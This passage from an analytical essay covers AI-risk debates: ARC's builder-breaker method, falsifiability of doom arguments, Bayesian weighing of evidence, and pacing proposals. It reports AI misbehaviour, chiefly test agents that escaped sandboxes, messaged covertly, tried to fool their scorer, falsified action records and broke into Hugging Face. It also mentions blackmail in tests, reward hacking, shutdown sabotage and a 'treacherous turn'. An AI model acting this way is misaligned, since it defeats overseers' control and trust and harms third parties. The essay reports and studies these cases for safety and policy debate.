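3. The builder describes the reporter that the training should produce, which translates the AI's own knowledge into honest answers.
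4. The breaker describes another reporter that the training could produce, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and says that.

Suppose the people are right about all 10,000 training cases. Both reporters then get a perfect score, and training doesn't favour the honest one. The first time a thief fools the camera, the honest reporter says the diamond is gone and the other says it is safe, so the breaker wins the round.

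The builder must now change the proposal. One idea is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that an honest reporter is simpler than one that imitates a person. The breaker replies that if the AI's understanding of the world is far more complicated than a human's, translating it could be harder than predicting what a human would think. The penalty would then favour the imitator. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. It paid $274,000 for the most useful ones, but none solved the problem.

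The breaker's task is deliberately easy, so the method can reject an algorithm that would have worked in practice. This does little harm when the algorithm exists only on paper and the builder can revise it in an afternoon. It would do much more harm if a regulator applied the same rule to finished products, since someone can describe a plausible way for almost anything to fail. The method also doesn't prove that an algorithm is safe if the breaker fails to break it.

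One researcher worried that if the hardest part of alignment is stating the problem precisely, a method that starts from well-defined problems will miss it. Christiano replied that a concrete problem doesn't have to be formal, and that it is enough to give several examples of a difficulty and show how each defeats a particular approach. He thought the sharp left turn hadn't met this standard, and the researcher largely accepted the reply. Another reader said that Christiano wanted concrete problems from MIRI, while MIRI wanted concrete solutions from everyone else. Christiano didn't think this described his work, since he spends much of his time looking for the best arguments that ARC's proposals will fail.

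### What the companies have published

By March 2023, less than four months after MIRI's challenge, Anthropic and members of DeepMind's alignment team had each published an outline of their approach. It isn't clear whether the challenge influenced either one. In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a paper of about 145 pages on the technical safety of human-level AI. To stop a model from pursuing harmful goals, the paper proposed training it with AI-assisted human supervision, and monitoring it and restricting its access in case the training failed. The paper presented this as a research agenda with many unsolved problems. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, objected that human-level AI is too poorly defined for anyone to evaluate such work scientifically.

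OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showed a critic a draft of the company's statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023) reproduces the critic's notes. The statement promised to change the company's plans significantly if the harms of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits. It didn't specify any test result or level of harm that would trigger the change, so nobody outside the company could tell whether OpenAI had broken the promise. One reader still took the promise to mean that OpenAI was ready to stop.

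Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) criticised the plan for its timing. It compared OpenAI to an oil company whose new fuel will flood every major city by 2031, before the solar power that environmentalists would have had ready in 2045. The environmentalists would be angry however nice the company's statement was. OpenAI argued that having the AI systems early speeds up safety research and gives society time to adjust. A critic can accept every technical step in OpenAI's plan and still think the company shouldn't be creating the problem so soon.

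OpenAI made a much more specific commitment in July 2023, when it set up a team to build an AI that could do alignment research. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get computing power. Because OpenAI had specified an amount, outsiders could ask whether it had kept its promise.

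The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, graded seven companies in July 2025. *Experts warn AI safety is falling behind rapid progress* reported that none scored above a D for planning against existential risks, and that the institute found none had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan". The best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. An advocacy group's grades are judgements, and the institute would probably have been hard to please. But its complaint is consistent with the companies' own publications, which described promising methods in some detail and were much vaguer about what the companies would do if those methods failed.

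In its 2023 outline, Anthropic said that making advanced AI safe might be impossible, in which case its job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm. The company would act as though safety might be impossible until it had enough evidence to the contrary. That puts the burden of persuasion on Anthropic itself, although it didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

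## Must a warning make testable predictions before it counts?

Some AI builders argue that a warning about future AI isn't credible unless tests on existing AI could prove it wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and their essay replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI. The book argues that if anyone uses methods like today's to build an AI far more capable than humans, the AI will pursue goals that nobody intended and kill everyone as a side effect.

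### What the essay demands

Barnett and colleagues want research on existing models showing that training gives them alien motives. They want the theory to make a prediction about today's systems that could turn out false, because otherwise no evidence could count against it. They also want evidence that developers can't make AI safe the way engineers made cars and aircraft safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing what went wrong.

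They call it unreasonable to demand proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They grant that it is logically possible for today's models to be hiding hostile goals, and they take seriously the dangers these models already show, such as flattering users and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). But they compare suspecting hidden hostility to suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office. Either could be true, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

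An online supplement to the book, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, offers evidence from existing models. Its examples include models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on programming tasks and encouraging users' delusions, and a chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases fit the theory that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human, so the cases better fit the theory that AIs have human drives. Neither side had said beforehand which kinds of misbehaviour its theory ruled out, so each could claim the same examples as support. One forum reader thought the question of whether the drives are alien or human was a distraction, since a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous.

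The two sides also disagree about what training resembles. The book compares it to evolution, which produced humans who want many things besides offspring. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network. They think upbringing is a closer comparison. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will almost certainly condemn it too. In a point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. points to extramarital sex, which upbringing has been much less successful at preventing.

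### Why a clean test might not carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares give good behaviour by today's AIs little weight because developers can only test safely before an AI is able to kill everyone, but their methods have to work afterwards. They make this argument in another supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. Suppose people are thinking of making their colleague Bob dictator of the country, so they let him play dictator of a town first. If Bob behaves well, that is weak evidence of what he would do with an army, because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job.

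One possible test is to trick a weak AI into believing that it could seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that could really seize power, and that nobody has tested a theory of how AI minds change between those two levels of capability. They compare the problem to Newton's physics, which passed every practical test for two centuries but fails near the speed of light. The main signs of this failure were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit.

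The Newton example also helps Mechanize's side. Astronomers could measure Mercury's orbit long before anyone could explain it, so it is fair to ask critics which anomalies to look for in today's models.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between the time before AI could take over and the time after. They expect AI systems to pass through a stage similar to Microsoft's, which can resist some attempts to control it but couldn't take over the world. During that stage, people could notice problems and correct them. This is a good reason to expect many useful lessons. But however gradual the progress, there will be a first AI that could succeed in taking over, and no earlier test can give an AI that option. S.K. adds that no known model could survive without humans, so a model that destroyed them would gain nothing, and both theories therefore predict good behaviour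 now.

It is harder to say how much the new option would change an AI's behaviour. In a discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant objected that such abstract arguments don't show that failure is likely. A defender of the book replied that testing someone who can't take over is obviously different from testing someone who can, but admitted to having little more detail to offer. This looks like the weakest part of the book's case. The difference is a good reason to distrust a clean test result, but it doesn't show that the AI would behave badly once it could take over.

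Another forum reader defended the use of logic without experiments, because some dangers may not appear until models are very capable. That is a fair point, but the book's argument also has premises about how training works today, and researchers can test those. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* takes the risk seriously, but agrees with Mechanize that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is effectively unfalsifiable. A warning seems to deserve consideration without testable predictions, but it seems to need them to justify the near certainty in the book's title.

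### How far one result should move a belief

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, meaning that current methods produce models that would turn on people if they could. Let *D* be the claim that the danger is real and *E* a new piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(*D* | *E*) = P(*E* | *D*) P(*D*) / [P(*E* | *D*) P(*D*) + P(*E* | not *D*) P(not *D*)].

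Everything depends on how strongly each theory predicted the evidence. The figures below are assumptions.

| Evidence | Expected if the danger is real | Expected if not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model behaves well in a test | 90% | 99% | 9% |
| It behaves badly in that test | 10% | 1% | 53% |
| A serious incident happens this year | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| No serious incident happens this year | 50% | 90% | 6% |

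With these numbers, good behaviour is evidence of safety, as Barnett and colleagues say, but the evidence is weak, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. Ten independent good results would lower the belief to about 4%. The millions of ordinary conversations with AI every day add much less evidence than the same number of independent results would, because a dangerous model with no chance of gaining power would behave well in nearly all of them for the same reason.

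The table also shows why each side should state its expectations beforehand. A critic who would raise the estimate to 36% after an incident has to lower it to 6% after a quiet year. After an incident, a builder might claim to have thought one was 45% likely even if AI is safe, which would raise the estimate only to 11%. But then a quiet year would have lowered it only to 9%, so the builder could not have treated quiet years as strong reassurance. If nobody writes the numbers down beforehand, the critic can count the incident heavily and ignore the quiet year, and the builder can do the opposite.

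Both sides also need to agree on what counts as an incident. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that models had sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, investigated and concluded that the models were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do. Such confusion is likely even if the danger isn't real.

A year without public incidents is weaker evidence against a warning if companies don't look for trouble or don't report it. According to the book's supplement, so many of the worrying examples involve Anthropic's models because other companies barely test for such behaviour. If only half of all serious incidents became public, a year without a public one would lower the 10% estimate to about 8% instead of 6%.

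### When no test can reassure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this warning to a defence of belief in God. Some people argue that seemingly pointless suffering is evidence against a perfectly good God. Sceptical theists answer that humans know too little to tell whether the suffering really is pointless. Their critics reply that, by this reasoning, a sceptical theist who found a dying child tied to a tree could not know whether rescuing the child would prevent some greater good.

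Danaher thinks Bostrom's warning could have equally awkward consequences. If an AI can hide both its abilities and its goals, then IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already have been plotting. One could conclude that the argument is absurd and go back to careful testing, or that people should shut down all AI research and hope no existing system has already turned against humans. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions, and asks people in the debate to decide how remote a possibility has to be before they can ignore it.

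Probabilities can resolve this dilemma. If dangerous and safe AIs are equally likely to pass a test, a pass leaves a 10% estimate of danger at 10%. It gives no reassurance and no new reason for alarm, so anyone who wants to shut down all research needs other grounds. Failures would also be equally common in safe and dangerous systems, so a critic couldn't cite them as signs of danger. Yudkowsky and Soares can still cite failures because they call the behaviour of language models "noisy" evidence, not worthless evidence.

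The right figure also depends on the model. Nobody had reason to think Watson could recognise a test, let alone plan around one. The possibility that a model is hiding something deserves much more weight if the model can do both.

### Can anyone estimate the risk of extinction?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on numbers like the 10% starting point in these examples. They say a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, from a reliable theory or from a good record of forecasting. Insurers can use data on past car accidents, and astronomers can estimate asteroid risk by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts with the help of physics, but nothing comparable exists for human extinction caused by AI.

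The remaining option is to judge a forecast by the forecaster's record. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that good results on ordinary questions can't show which group to trust. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet under a common scoring rule it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the first is better.

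They also argue that the burden of evidence falls on people who cite high estimates of extinction risk, because those people use the estimates to justify limits on freedom. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably increase the risk.

A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. This reply seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the numbers is strong, but it doesn't support the claim that restrictions would increase the risk, which needs its own evidence.

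*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people track who is usually right about AI progress. That works for questions that will be answered in the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think are worth forecasting. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal shows why counting past harm doesn't give a reliable estimate of extinction risk. A trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk, but it would describe current technology, not the systems that worry people.

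Even a precise number can be ambiguous. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of improving them. Anyone who gives a 10% estimate should therefore say which precautions they are assuming.

People who distrust each other's starting estimates can still agree on how much weight to give new evidence. An incident that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, as in the table, would raise an estimate of 0.38% to about 1.9% and one of 3% to about 13%. The two forecasters' estimates would still be far apart, but both would have multiplied their odds by five. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, likewise urges policymakers to use tools for handling uncertainty that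 don't require a single probability.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

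The agents' main motive was to pass the test. Many had impossible tasks and hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for other agents. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records METR examined. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot". It also revealed that the agents had misunderstood the scoring. Most already had an answer, obtained by cheating, that would have passed.

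In one of the other cases OpenAI published, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a flaw in its testing environment and copied the original. It considered whether this was allowed and went ahead. OpenAI found that training had rewarded such elaborate cheating, and that the cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

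Both sides can cite this finding as evidence. OpenAI didn't want a model that cheats, which fits the book's argument that developers don't get what they intend. But the training rewarded cheating, which fits Mechanize's argument that a model learns what its training teaches.

Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as one of the plausible risks, and OpenAI calls it a primary driver of the attack. But Barnett and colleagues had also described harmful behaviour as rare, whereas more than half of the agents that exchanged messages joined the attack. These agents lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have, and when OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, the tendency to break into computer systems fell more than a hundredfold.

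Some critics had come closer before the incident. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reported that models cheat and oversell their work, mostly on difficult tasks. Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* made dated predictions, and Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #181* that those for 2026 had mostly come true. So it's wrong to say that critics in general never predict anything, although a correct forecast of how fast AI improves doesn't show what an AI would do with power.

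The incident is mixed evidence on whether developers can fix problems as they appear. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its importance. They accidentally erased the board when they rebuilt the affected system, and the agents had a new one by July 8. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. The problem was therefore fixable, but only once people noticed it. The book's claim is about a failure that leaves nobody to fix anything, so no incident that people survive can test it directly.

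Nothing in these reports shows that the agents wanted to harm people or take over. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. But *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a forum post about the reports, stresses that no agent alerted a human.

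The incident is close to the strongest possible evidence that agents will break rules to pass a test they can't pass honestly. It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because agents might cheat like this even if that danger isn't real. A reader might start with a 10% belief in the danger, and think such an incident had a 50% chance of happening if the danger is real and a 35% chance if it isn't. The incident should then raise that belief to about 14%, far short of the 36% in the table. Neither side published such estimates beforehand, so nobody can say how far the incident should have changed their views.

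The investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, relying heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. The investigators didn't assess the company's safeguards. Still, no law required OpenAI to release so much, as Platformer pointed out. A less open company would have left fewer signs of trouble in the public record.

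### Testable claims from builders

Cotra, who was also one of the three investigators, applies Mechanize's complaint to the builders. She finds companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI too vague to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. She says the incidents of 2026 and faster AI progress have already persuaded several researchers and industry leaders, including Amodei, that development should slow down.

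Sceptics of AI danger have also made predictions, often unintentionally. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls the objection that AI would be dangerous only if companies could "magically" obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing power. This implied that companies would not obtain that much, but they later did so by ordinary means.

A builder who believes that gradual fixes work could predict that, with monitoring on, no agent in the next 100,000 hard or impossible tasks will break into an outside system. A critic could predict that at least one will, and that cheating will become more common among agents that believe nobody is watching. Each could add a probability and name the result that would change their mind. A company could test both predictions with the systems it already has, without anyone building a superintelligence.

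## What would a slowdown be used for?

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Builders often replied by asking what anyone would do with the six months.

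Under the letter's proposal, companies and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The protocols would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal trials. Researchers would make existing models more reliable and easier to understand. Governments would create AI regulators, keep track of large stocks of computing power and make companies liable for the harm their models did. If the companies didn't agree to a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose one.

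Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, asked why the pause should last six months and not six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. Sam Altman thought the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team, saw no realistic way to stop every company unless governments stepped in, which he thought would be terrible policy. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little.

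Aaronson's question about resuming was the hardest to answer. The letter listed tasks but gave no test for whether the protocols were good enough, so nobody could have said in September 2023 whether the pause had succeeded. Six months was also much too short for the governments' share of the work. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law.

### A ban with conditions

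The institute's next big statement, in October 2025, had no time limit. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, complained that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The signatories didn't say which scientists would have to agree, how many of them, or how to tell that a company was developing superintelligence rather than a better programming assistant. A company could have accepted the ban and trained its next model anyway. But the statement clearly puts the burden of persuasion on builders, who would have to convince scientists and the public before going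 ahead. Lawmakers often adopt a principle like that before anyone writes the definitions.

Researchers at MIRI supplied some definitions a month later in a draft international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to register it and accept monitoring. The researchers admitted that governments did not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

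### Why Amodei changed his mind

Dario Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

He gives two reasons for wanting to slow down now. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

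His remedy is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting it. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

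The second step could break competition law. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei admits this step would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the US government.

Brittney Ball, a documentation engineer, also lists the four uses Anthropic's CEO gives for the extra time. One is operational excellence, by which he means better monitoring, more secure test environments and fewer mistakes in training data. The others are training models to behave well, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and a wider range of tests, because he says more capable models get better at appearing aligned while hiding problems. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) highlighted his estimate that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

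That estimate implies a drastic slowdown. If the botnet swarm marks the critical level of capability and would otherwise arrive in 6 to 12 months, companies would have to spread that progress over 18 to 24 months to gain one year. That is a third to a half of the current pace. To gain two years, they would have to slow to between a fifth and a third of the current pace.

Other executives quickly agreed. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down.

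### Fourteen days and six weeks

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, compulsory testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

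Anthropic would try a 14-day version of the slowdown by itself. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

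He still thinks a full pause is "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

This last condition shifts the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2023 outline put it on the claim that safety is possible, but in the 2026 essay, work continues unless someone changes the company's mind. A company could follow both policies for a while, but they lead to opposite decisions if the evidence stays unclear, and Amodei doesn't say what evidence would make Anthropic stop.

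### How much time would this buy?

The AI Futures Project put Amodei's measures into its forecasting model. Lifland estimates that if companies applied a 60-to-90-day waiting period to every improvement from January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later, and nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's 14-day period would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay, and the other estimates are very uncertain.

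Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, got a higher figure for the 14-day wait but still found it hopeless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed that there would be six more generations of models before humans lost control and that nothing would advance during each wait, which gives a total delay of 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström advises stopping the car, whereas he first described Amodei as proposing to slow to 50 km/h. After reading the sequel, he changed that speed to 85.

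Under Häggström's assumptions, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, so the waiting period Amodei wants the law to require would give the extra year he asked for, but under Lifland's assumptions it would give less than half a year. Most of the difference comes from what researchers can do while they wait. If they can keep working with last month's model, which is nearly as good, a wait slows them down only a little. A waiting period is therefore hard to evaluate until somebody specifies which work has to stop.

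Amodei's fifth principle, pacing, might provide the rest of the time. He would block companies from training or deploying models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. The advantage of a cap is that inspectors can measure computing power, whereas Amodei's rule requires someone to judge whether safety has improved enough, and experts disagree about how to do that.

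### Is a year or two enough?

Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI, even with AI systems helping them. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a slowdown probably has to include China.

The pause he calls for is the first step in his group's sequence of plans, and is meant to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. Possible deals to follow it include Plan A, the group's own proposal, and Plan S, MIRI's draft agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would switch to Plan B and resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

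These plans cover what should happen if negotiations fail, which the 2023 letter did not. Their weakest part is the initial pause, which might persuade China that the United States is serious or might let Chinese companies catch up while talks drag on. China had already called pacing a "Cold War tactic" in September, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Amodei mentions a more hopeful sign in his sequel, a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

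Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the theory behind the essays. He thinks Amodei must believe that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei calls that strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices put pressure on its rivals to copy them. Amodei concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but thinks even the best practices Anthropic has in mind are far from adequate for superintelligence. If so, better practices don't justify a faster race. He does support much of the proposed legislation, and agrees with Amodei that states should usually be free to pass stricter laws than the federal government.

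Neither Amodei nor Mowshowitz can prove his position. Amodei offers his company's record, which covers only current models, and Mowshowitz hasn't shown that the same methods will fail on much stronger ones. Since Amodei is the one who wants to keep building, and he himself says the possible harm is very great, he seems to owe more evidence than a statement of belief.

### Should a builder set the terms?

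Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei is sincere but shouldn't decide how fast AI develops. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that all three steps would benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei wants governments to require practices that Anthropic already has, and Karpf remarks that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking the company public. Karpf would rather see existing agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the law more aggressively.

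Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, also thinks the call for pacing may be sincere but would help the leading companies strategically by giving them time to reduce the "overhangs" that advances in their models have created.

A proposal can benefit the person who makes it and still be right, so these motives don't show that the plan is bad, but they are a good reason to have someone else write the rules. Karpf was replying to the first essay, and the sequel partly addresses his criticism. It supports giving the government power to block a model's training and its release, and says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued. But Anthropic alone decided on 14 days and can decide to end the experiment.

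Häggström has the opposite complaint, that Amodei leaves too much to the government. Amodei recommends a delay of 60 to 90 days for everyone but won't adopt it alone. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever rivals do. This is part of a wider argument over whether companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander wrote against the idea in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin replied in favour of it.

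### The case against slowing down

Some people think a slowdown would do more harm than the danger it is meant to reduce. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the forum writer wolajacy (2026) argues that recent AI progress depends on huge investment, which depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an AI winter, a long period of little funding or interest. AI would then advance only as computer chips gradually improved. Wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

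Suppose that carrying on has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that a pause would halve this to 10% but has a probability *w* of ending progress for good. If never building superintelligence is as bad as the catastrophe, the pause is better when

*w* + (1 − *w*) × 10% < 20%,

which means when *w* is below about 11%. If it is half as bad, the limit rises to 25%. Someone who thinks a permanent end is likely should therefore oppose the pause even while taking the danger seriously.

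The argument is much weaker if the winter is temporary. AI has been through at least two winters, in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, and research recovered from both. A third might delay medical progress by decades, which would be a serious loss but a much smaller one than never having the technology. Anyone who uses this argument against a pause needs evidence that investors would stay away permanently. Waiting periods of a few weeks also seem unlikely to deter investors, given that Amodei announced his while Anthropic's own shares were on the market.

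Venkatesh Rao also favors progress but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), he sums up the idea as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, rejects the warnings themselves. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), he calls the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book extremely incorrect and says Amodei's proposal was never going to succeed. He also reports that the White House pushed back against the September essay.

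### Could critics have answered in 2023?

Amodei's question already had a partial answer when people first asked it. In April 2023, the Future of Life Institute followed its letter with seven policy recommendations, including mandatory outside audits, controls on access to computing power and measures to stop models from leaking. That March, Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, had proposed a way to enforce limits on training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with what the company had declared. Akash's plan for drug-style approval also dates from 2023.

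Amodei's comparison with bacteria is only partly right about research. In October 2023, researchers at his company, Anthropic, separated a tiny language model's internal activity into thousands of features that people could interpret. Seven months later they applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found millions. Interpretability is one of Amodei's four uses for extra time, and in this case a method tested on a very simple model also worked on a much larger one.

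His argument is stronger for agents. Researchers in 2023 could not have studied anything like the Hugging Face attack, because no model could have carried it out, and a six-month pause would have ended before any could. If people will tolerate only one slowdown, researchers would learn more about this kind of failure from a pause in 2026 than from one in 2023.

But that is a reason to postpone the pause, not the work of making one possible. People can design a chip that keeps records, train inspectors or draft an agreement with China without having a deceptive model to study. A good answer in 2023 would have been to use the time to build the means to slow down later.

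Three years later, much of that work had still not been done. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

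### Better plans or lost years?

The proposals did become more specific.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Not stated |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Indefinitely | Scientific consensus and public support |
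| Amodei, autumn 2026 | Using new models to improve later ones, and the pace of progress overall | 60 to 90 days per model; an extra year or two overall | The end of each waiting period; safety improvements for blocked models |
| Lifland, December 2026 | All AI research and development, then whatever a treaty limits | Many years | High confidence in how to build dangerous AI safely |

There is some evidence that the builders' question deserves credit for this. Lifland's group had written about waiting periods before Amodei proposed one, so a critic's concrete idea may have reached a builder who could use it. Lifland and Häggström could also calculate that a specific number, 14 days, was too small, which they could not have done with a general promise to be careful.

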